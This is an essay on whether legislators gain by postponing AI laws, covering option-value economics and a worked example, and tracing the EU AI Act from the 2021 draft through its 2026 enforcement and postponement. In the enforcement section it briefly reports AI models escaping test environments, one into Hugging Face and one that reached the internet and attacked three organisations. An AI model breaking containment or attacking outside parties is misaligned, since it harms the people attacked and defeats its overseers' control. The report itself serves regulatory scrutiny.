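# Postponing AI laws until the technology settles

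## Why legislators wait, and when waiting pays

A framework AI statute sets general rules or principles for artificial intelligence (AI) across sectors, unlike a rule for a single use such as deepfakes. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Many of its duties concern high-risk AI (some other statutes say high-impact), meaning uses that lawmakers single out for stricter treatment, such as hiring or medical care. Newer texts also cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can use for many different tasks. Drafters often set a compute threshold, which is the number of operations used in training above which a model faces the strictest duties. Taiwan and South Korea have each passed a basic act, a framework statute that states principles, assigns tasks and leaves the detail to secondary rules. These are the decrees, regulations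 or delegated acts that the executive makes under powers from the statute.

Since the EU published the first draft of its AI Act in 2021, several legislatures have postponed AI laws, rewritten them midway or suspended duties already enacted. They commonly say that AI is changing too fast to legislate for, which can be a poor reason to wait even when they sincerely believe it.

### Forms of delay

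A government can wait by not introducing a bill, as the United Kingdom has so far. A legislature can stall a bill it already has, as Canada's Parliament did until the bill died. After passing a law, lawmakers can defer its application, so that some or all of the duties start at a later date; the EU and Colorado have both moved such a date back. South Korea chose a grace period, in which the duties are in force but the authority announces that it will not investigate or fine for a time. Snow (2026) surveyed the field for Quartz in *Nobody is governing AI* and found AI rules absent, stuck in committee or under attack almost everywhere.

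Each form of postponement puts firms and the public in a different position. If there is no bill, a company has nothing to prepare for. If a bill has stalled, the company has a text that may never become binding. Under deferred application, it has a text and a date, so it can start hiring and testing, but a second postponement then penalises the companies that prepared on time. During a grace period, the duty exists in law and a customer may well write it into a contract, but nobody is fined for ignoring it.

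### What legislators wait for

Legislators who say they are waiting may be waiting for any of three things. The most ambitious is a settled technology, in which the main kinds of AI system are stable enough for a legal definition to last. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, explains that waiting for a clearer path is tempting because people can see only a short distance ahead. The EU is the usual cautionary example because its lawmakers had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht uses the Act to ask when it is too early to regulate something that changes this quickly. A commentary in Lawfare, an American online journal on law and security, argues that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by delaying too long.

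Others want evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from the American debate. Governor Gavin Newsom called for empirical evidence when he vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024. Members of Congress who opposed the same bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms it targeted. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes the difficulty with this position as the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act too early, a useless measure may become permanent, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

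Third, legislators can wait to see how other countries' laws turn out and copy what works. BasisPoint Insight's *World’s Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten* defends India's restraint on the grounds that, in a country so large and administratively complex, rewriting a premature law could cost more than waiting. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* describes the drawback of waiting in the United States, where each month without a federal law lets the states and foreign competitors write standards that Congress may later have to accept.

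Of the three, foreign experience looks like the safest to wait for, because statutes are public and their effects show within a few years. But legislators elsewhere learn only if the first jurisdiction applies its law, so when it postpones the law's duties, they have to wait too.

Some opponents of early legislation are not waiting for the technology to settle. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that judges should extend existing law case by case, and that lawmakers should not chase technology however fast it moves. New information would not change that position, so it is a mistake to count it as an argument for delay.

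### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual theoretical argument for thinking carefully about timing comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, Collingridge wrote, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Late control is expensive because the technology has become entrenched. Other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it means changing them too.

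People who want an AI law now can cite the entrenchment half of Collingridge's dilemma, and people who want to wait can cite the ignorance half. The dilemma does not settle when to legislate, but Collingridge also proposed remedies, which mostly come down to choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Collingridge defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy once the decision turns out to be mistaken, and advised people to prefer options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. The bad examples were nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which were all big, slow to build and ruinous to change. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but a statute also has a control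 cost, which matters most in the arithmetic below.

The dilemma is also less absolute than the famous sentence suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviews several decades of American and international experience and finds that societies have often managed it. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, as when a new factory process emits well-understood pollutants. Civil aviation and nuclear power, whose risks were harder to calculate, became safe through redundant precautions at a limited number of sites under competent operators. The hard cases include what Parson calls weakly defined technologies, such as AI, where one name covers many different activities. Rules that target the name tend to cover too much or too little, and developers can work around overly rigid boundaries, as researchers did with early attempts to ban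 cloning and stem-cell work.

Whether to wait seems to depend on the kind of AI law. A rule against discrimination in hiring, or against faked sexual images, addresses a harm that courts already recognise, so its drafters have little reason to wait for the technology to settle. The case for waiting is strongest for a framework statute, which has to define AI itself.

### The option value of waiting

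Economists make the case for delay more exact with the option value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by deciding later, with better information, instead of now. The idea comes from a short paper on conservation, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farming or keep it. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest, which may hold useful genetic material, is not. Clearing is final, but an owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis picks whichever has the higher expected value, clearing now or preserving forever, so it leaves out the choice of waiting to find out.

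The OECD textbook chapter *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example. Keeping the forest brings 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while clearing it after the wait brings 140 either way. An owner who waits can keep a valuable forest for 320 or clear an ordinary one for 140, whereas an owner who commits now has to accept whatever comes. Waiting has this advantage only if the outcome is uncertain, the step cannot be undone, and there is a real prospect of learning.

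Parisi and colleagues (2004), in *The value of waiting in lawmaking*, carried the idea over to legislation by treating a new law as an investment. Lawmakers spend effort they cannot get back, the benefits are uncertain, and they can choose the date. In that model, as Fagan and Khan summarise it, lawmakers hold off to the extent that

- the cost of making the law is sunk,
- the legal environment is becoming more certain,
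- the value of having the rule grows over time, and
- its short-term benefits are small.

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that a regulator who holds back on AI keeps an option open, and that the value of this option should count in deciding whether to regulate now. Rinehart also argues that a new statute would bring fewer short-term benefits than its supporters assume, because the United States already has more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, as well as discrimination law, consumer protection and product recalls.

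Legislatures can repeal the laws they pass, but they seldom do. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* bases its case for caution on how rarely regulations are removed. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 is an example of an early law that fit the technology poorly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that, read literally, the Act allowed people to be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse or opening non-work websites on an office computer.

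The forest analogy has a weak point. The forest stays the same while its owner waits, but companies keep building and selling AI systems while a legislature waits, and those systems become harder to dislodge. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on controls can't be recovered and warming that happens during a delay can't be reversed. A case for delaying AI laws is therefore incomplete if it considers only the irreversible effects of legislating and not those of waiting.

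*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that a postponed decision counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses and a real decision at the end. A legislature that can pass a bill at any time has that right, but one that binds itself to do nothing for a fixed number of years gives up part of it. Leicht makes this objection to a proposed American moratorium, arguing that the need to act on AI might become urgent at any point.

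### Information that does not arrive

The main objection to waiting is that legislators never get the information they are waiting for if the technology keeps changing. By the time they understand one generation of systems, the next has replaced it. The economics supports this objection in principle, and the OECD chapter states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, meaning that information about the forest arrives with time, whether or not anyone clears it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this assumption for AI. In the study behind Economic Policy's *Learning about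 potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans argues that lost jobs, misinformation and disruption in schools are hard to see in a laboratory, so people would learn little from a pause in deployment, and faster adoption would reveal the harms sooner. The argument depends heavily on people being able to reverse the deployment if it goes badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both time and deployment, and conclude that regulators should cap how fast a developer may scale up and adjust the cap as knowledge comes in.

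All of these models are about slowing the technology. Passing a law late does not slow it, and a government would normally need a law to slow adoption. People who cite Acemoglu and Lensman in favour of legislative delay therefore have the argument backwards. Gans's argument gives some support to waiting, because the legislature will at least see what unregulated deployment does, but it will not see how its own rules work. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to include learning that comes only from putting the law into effect. For AI that learning could be large, because nobody knows what a risk assessment costs a hospital until hospitals have to write them.

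Evidence of harm, too, depends partly on law. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Without a duty to report, the company that has the evidence decides whether anyone else sees it. Casper and colleagues therefore want rules that produce information, such as documentation and disclosure requirements, to come first, without waiting for proof. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute, because a transparency duty is easy to repeal and produces the evidence that the cautious side asks for.

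The objection that AI technology may never settle is strongest against waiting until it does, and weaker when legislators are waiting to see how a foreign statute performs. It also counts against hasty drafting, because if the technology keeps changing, any fixed text will become outdated, including one passed now.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations trade off. Over ten years, AI may develop in either of two equally likely directions, and a law drafted for one does not suit the other. A law that fits is worth +10 a year, one that does not fit is worth −6, and having no law is worth 0. A law passed before the direction is known therefore has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 a year.

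| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with a law nobody can change | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Wait two years, learn the direction, then act | 2 × 0 + 8 × 10 | 80 |
| Act now, learn the direction after two years, amend a misfit at a one-off cost of 5 | ½ × (10 × 10) + ½ × (2 × (−6) + 8 × 10 − 5) = 50 + 31.5 | 81.5 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then pass a law nobody can change | 2 × 0 + 8 × 2 | 16 |
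| Wait two years, learn the direction, then act, when each year without a law costs 3 | 2 × (−3) + 8 × 10 | 74 |

The first two rows cover the case that advocates of delay usually describe, in which the law can't be changed once passed and two years will reveal the direction. There, waiting is worth 80 and legislating now is worth 20, so the option value of waiting is 60.

The third row drops the assumption that the law is fixed, and the advantage of waiting disappears. If an amendment reduces the payoff by *c*, acting now yields ½ × 100 + ½ × (68 − *c*), or 84 − *c*/2, which is more than the 80 from waiting as long as *c* is below 8. The early law earns an expected 2 a year, or 4 in total, during the two years in which the waiting legislature has no law, and lawmakers need to amend it only half the time. If each year without a law also reduces the payoff by 3, waiting yields 74, and acting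 now is better as long as *c* is below 20.

In the fourth row, two years pass and nobody learns anything. The legislature loses two years of a law worth 2 a year, and ends with 16 instead of 20.

If the technology never settles, the ability to amend a law is worth far more than waiting. Suppose the direction in the example is set by a fresh coin toss every two years, with the result visible at the start of each period. A legislature that waits two years and then passes an unchangeable law gets 20 from two years of good fit and an average of 2 a year for the remaining six, for a total of 32. A legislature that acts at once and amends whenever necessary gets 4 in the first period and 20 in each of the next four, minus 5 for an amendment at half of the four changeovers, for a total of 74.

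The choice between waiting and acting now depends on whether information will arrive and how easily lawmakers can change the law. The numbers used here favour legislation in one respect, because even a law passed without knowing the technology's direction has a positive expected value. That would no longer be true if a misfit were valued at −12 instead of −6. Waiting two years to learn the direction would then be better than acting now (80 against 78), even if lawmakers could amend the law at no loss. If no information were coming, the best choice would be no law. Anyone who thinks a mistaken AI law would do more harm than a good one would do good therefore has a reason to wait, however well the law is drafted.

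How hard a law is to amend depends a good deal on how it is written. Parliaments take years to reopen a statute, and companies that have paid to comply with the old version will resist changes or ask for a softer law. Drafters can make a law easier to update by leaving technical detail to secondary rules, which a ministry can revise on its own. They can also add a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine the law or its definitions by a set date, or a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest proposes contingent laws, in which different provisions take effect automatically depending on how AI develops. Parson favours controls that regulators can tighten or loosen, but concedes that this moves authority from elected bodies towards technical ones.

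The same reasoning applies to laws already passed. When the economist and former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause in the EU's AI Act, The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) replied that merely delaying rigid rules solves nothing. In the example, such a pause leaves *c* unchanged.

### What to ask of an actual delay

Legislatures do not publish what they expect to gain or lose by waiting, so the evidence has to come from the record of each delay, starting with who asked for it and why. A minister may blame the pace of technology when the bill was actually held up by an election, a trade dispute or a disagreement over which ministry takes charge. The firms that the law would bind may also ask for the delay. *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, a formal model of such lobbying, shows that a party who prefers delay can keep a decision-maker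 waiting with the prospect of further information, which makes waiting look more worthwhile.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on how long it lasts. In the first version of the example, each extra year of waiting subtracts 10, so a legislature that takes eight years to learn the direction ends up with 20, no better than if it had legislated on the first day without knowing it. A delay with a known end also disrupts companies' planning less than one that keeps being extended.

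The example sets the value of no law at 0 and then at −3. In a real country, the right figure depends on whether privacy, consumer and sector rules already cover the worst harms while legislators wait. Rinehart's long list of existing American rules is an argument about this figure in the United States, and it may not hold elsewhere.

The last thing to check is how the text changed between the first version and the final one. If the final version corrects a mismatch with the technology that came to light during the wait, such as a definition that left out chatbots, the legislature learned something by waiting. If the text stayed the same or only became less demanding, the delay served some other purpose.

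## The European Union rewrites its draft after ChatGPT

The European Union never formally decided to wait for AI to settle. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, roughly halfway through the three-year ordinary procedure. Legislators spent much of the remaining time adding rules for general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had lacked. Some observers conclude that the EU started too early, and others that working on an unfinished draft was a good way to learn.

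Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament each adopt an amended version. The three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each.

### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people do with it. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the legislative file, the Commission wanted to ban some practices, set stringent requirements for high-risk systems, impose limited transparency requirements on another group, and leave the rest largely alone. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, notes that a program that screens job applicants could face strict obligations, while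 a spam filter would not. This approach looks sensible for a fast-moving field, since unfair hiring does the same harm whatever software is used.

Sorting AI systems into risk categories works only if each system has an identifiable use, and a large language model has no particular one. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, explain the technical change behind the problem. Older machine-learning models each learned one task from one labelled dataset, so a developer had to build a new model for each new task. Around 2020, developers began training "foundation models" on very large and varied data and adapting the same model to many tasks. Under the 2021 text, a firm that turned a foundation model into a tool for ranking CVs would have had to meet the high-risk duties, including those on training data it had never seen, while the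 company that trained the model could have escaped them.

### The gap before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and other respondents pointed out this gap in the public consultation of August 2021. Uuk leads the institute's European policy work and helped shape the provisions that later filled the gap, so this history comes from someone with a stake in it, but the sequence of events supports it. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France, which took over the chair in 2022, proposed handling it separately from other AI systems. *Byte by byte*, a 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, records that members of Parliament were debating the subject by the summer of 2022.

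The Council adopted its position in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, so its negotiators must have written most of it earlier. The Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose AI systems too, but left the hard questions to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to an intense push by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on "downstream deployers", the businesses that use a model for a specific purpose. Governments may also not have known yet what to require of a model's developer.

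### Parliament's foundation models and the final bargain

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament had not yet voted, so it was the first institution able to respond in its own draft. In March its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would label many harmless activities high-risk. He had a point, since the proposal would have put a chatbot that drafts birthday speeches in the same category as one that marks exams.

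Parliament then tried a different design and created duties for foundation models as such. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at Covington, set out the committee text article by article. Providers would have had to

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, "prior and throughout development",
- check their data sources for suitability and bias,
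- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability and cybersecurity,
- follow sustainability standards, and
- write technical documentation and enter the model in an EU database before release.

Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and proposed a new body, the AI Office.

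In the trilogues that autumn, negotiators discussed a top tier of "very capable foundation models", whose developers would face regular checks by outside auditors. France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's team walked out of one meeting. The three institutions reached agreement on the night of 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

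| Text | What it covered | Duties for general-purpose AI | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Uses of AI systems | None as such | The whole question of models |
| Council position, December 2022 | General-purpose AI systems | Some of the high-risk requirements | How to apply them, for the Commission to settle |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | Risk reduction, data checks, documentation, registration, copyright summary | Guidance from an AI Office |
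| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI models, with a stricter tier for systemic risk | Documentation and copyright duties for most; evaluation, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for the top tier | Detail in a code of practice; a compute threshold that the Commission can change |

For most of this period, no EU rule specifically addressed AI models. Developers still had to obey the 2016 data protection regulation, and the Commission and Google announced a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the years before the Act took effect.

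### The lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory drew on meetings registered by members of Parliament and documents it obtained through freedom-of-information requests. By 12 October 2023, members had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry. These counts show whom members and officials met, but not whether any meeting changed the text of the law.

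The companies' own position papers are better evidence, because their requests can be compared with the Act. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that the law should address the risks of applications and not the technology, as OpenAI had argued shortly before releasing ChatGPT. Both were in effect defending the structure of the 2021 draft, and they lost. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses, and later asked negotiators to reject the top tier altogether, but it lost on both points. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but a version of it survived. Meta had sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of articles.

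Other requests look more successful. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, four days before the tiered plan became public, Microsoft argued that the Act should bind only the most capable models. Parliament had wanted every foundation model to be subject to a duty to reduce risks, and negotiators narrowed that duty to the top tier. Microsoft also asked them to exempt models that are not placed on the market, and the final definition leaves out models used purely for research, development or prototyping. Microsoft's request can't fully explain that exemption, because Parliament itself wanted to exempt most research. The exemption became very important in 2026.

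European industry joined in. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the French start-up Mistral AI, helped to organise a letter in which 150 companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs. France hoped that Mistral would build a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. The model rules therefore nearly failed in late 2023 because of industrial policy, not because of a belief that the technology was moving too fast to regulate.

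Corporate Europe Observatory, writing before the December deal, feared that the requirements would be severely weakened or scrapped. Some were weakened, but the Act binds model developers directly, which the 2021 proposal did not do.

### The final regime

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. It does not use "foundation model" or "generative AI" as legal categories, although both terms were central to Parliament's text six months earlier.

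Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give downstream developers the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only meet the two copyright-related duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact across the EU market. Providers in this tier, open or closed, must also

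- evaluate the model and attack it deliberately to find weaknesses,
- assess and mitigate the risks,
- report serious incidents, and
- protect the model against theft and misuse.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about twelve days. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Under Prighter's copy of Article 51, the Commission can also put a model in the top tier on other grounds, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

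Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more ordinary models exceed it, so the top tier stops being exclusive. The drafters expected this, and Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through delegated acts, without new legislation.

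By early 2026 the threshold already looked outdated. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while the Commission postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk and on energy reporting. The EU can correct this part of the Act easily, but as of that spring it had not done so. Part of the reason may be that companies plan around the threshold, and each change makes the rules less predictable for them.

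### The code of practice

The Act requires providers to evaluate models and mitigate risks, but barely describes how. Legislators left the details to a code of practice, which the AI Office organised and nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that follows the code can use it to show compliance until formal technical standards exist. Providers that don't follow it must show compliance some other way.

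The drafting history supports this approach. Negotiators had changed the basic legal category three times in about a year, and methods for testing dangerous capabilities were changing at least as fast. The Commission can revise a code without asking Parliament and 27 governments to vote again. In the previous section's worked example, this lowers *c*, the cost of amending a law that turns out to fit badly.

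Delegation also has drawbacks. Uuk concedes that critics reasonably question relying so heavily on a voluntary instrument. Corporate Europe Observatory warned in 2023 that writing the details outside the legislature favours companies with the staff to attend every meeting, and quoted an anonymous participant in technical standard-setting who described consultants sitting on committees without disclosing their clients. That evidence concerns standards bodies rather than the code, but the same imbalance in staff and money would affect a drafting process with a thousand participants.

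The code also came late, on 10 July 2025, and the duties it explains began to apply on 2 August. More than twenty companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to spend that year helping companies comply. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quoted an official who said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but that larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. This suggests a limit to how far firms will comply without penalties.

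On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's duties for high-risk uses were postponed in 2026 and will start later still.

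The timing gave the Commission a hard first case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

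The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. It approached developers that had not published the required training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries, which fits the official's complaint in March.

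In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it also asked them how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc 2026). The Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies.

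Four months is too short to judge the regime, and the staff is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety work as a whole. Pour Demain, a policy group whose study is cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and others complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

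### Did the law come too early?

People who favor postponing AI laws can argue that the Commission should have waited, because it built its law around the uses of AI just before the most important AI products stopped having a definite use. They can point to Gstrein and colleagues, who write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators.

Uuk calls this story tidy but incomplete. Respondents had described the gap fifteen months before ChatGPT, two Council presidencies had worked on it, and the institutions revised the text while it was still a draft. In Uuk's account, ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore.

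The dates support Uuk's account of who knew what, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which has no reason to favour the legislators, confirms the debate of summer 2022. But the legislators had not fully worked out how to fill the gap they knew about. The Council's text of December 2022, which shows how far they had got without ChatGPT, borrowed requirements from the high-risk list and left the Commission to settle the rest. The separate duties for model developers, the summary of training content and the systemic-risk tier all came later, so Uuk's account understates how much of the final regime depended on the extra year.

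The bigger weakness of the "too early" reading is that it treats the whole Act as obsolete when only one part was missing. Employers still used software to reject applicants after November 2022, and the Act's risk categories survived the negotiations. Legislators were able to keep the law, which regulated uses, and add a chapter about models.

If the EU had adopted the Act in mid-2022, the law would have had no definition of a general-purpose model, no documentation or copyright duties for developers, no incident reporting and no AI Office with power over models. OpenAI would have faced, at most, limited transparency duties for its chatbot. But with the same two-year run-up, rules on hiring and other high-risk uses might have applied from mid-2024, and the EU could have added rules for general-purpose models by amendment. The EU can amend quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed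 postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) shows that the postponement was law by the end of the following July.

That amendment relieved companies of burdens, however, and one that imposed new duties on model developers would have faced the opposition seen in 2023. Four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which together are well above that share, among the states that challenged Parliament's position that autumn. The four accepted the model rules as part of a large package, with an election approaching and three years of work at stake. It is doubtful that they would have accepted the same rules separately. Because the draft was still open, legislators had more information and bargaining power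 than they would have had after adopting a law in 2022. Canada's government also proposed late amendments on general-purpose AI, but its bill never became law.

If the EU had waited two more years and adopted the Act in mid-2026, legislators would have known much more about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Even after the Act had passed, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Legislators could also have picked a more current compute threshold, although they can do that anyway. Most importantly, they might have dealt with models that escape during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents because of its research exemption. People who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Act could still apply, because the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

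Lawmakers could have thought of covering that case without waiting. Parliament's 2023 text already required developers to reduce risks throughout development, although its research exemption might have undone some of this. A longer delay would have supplied evidence for the requirement, but in the meantime the Commission would have had no right to question OpenAI or Anthropic about the incidents and could have relied only on what the companies chose to publish.

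The episode also shows a limit of flexible drafting. Legislators made the threshold and the code easy to change because they expected both to become outdated. The research exemption is in the Act itself, so if the lawyers are right, only another amendment by Parliament and the Council can close the gap.

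## The European Union postpones duties already enacted

EU legislators later postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than the newer duties on AI models, where ChatGPT had upset the EU's plans. Providers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight and make the systems robust. Under the 2024 Act the duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

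In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving both dates in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the date for hiring software by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the date for products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

### From a floating date to a fixed one

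The European Commission had proposed that the duties start after it formally decided that enough technical standards, guidelines and similar aids existed, rather than on fixed dates. High-risk uses would have had to comply six months after that decision, and by December 2027 at the latest. AI in products would have had to comply twelve months after it, and by August 2028 at the latest.

This design is close to one that the economics of waiting would support, since the delay would have ended when the missing information arrived. But businesses would have faced a "moving target", according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, because the Commission could have started the countdown to the duties at any time. Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and kept the latest possible start dates, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards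 come early.

The EU negotiated the postponement quickly by its own standards, but only just in time. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Council's position to 13 March 2026 and Parliament's to 26 March. By 17 April the two sides had provisionally agreed on most of the text, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final deal, expected that month, was delayed by a disagreement over AI in regulated products. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. For the first half of 2026, then, a vendor of hiring software had to prepare for the August deadline without knowing whether it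 would still apply.

| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Six months after the Commission's decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | Twelve months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028, with machinery moved to its own safety law |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
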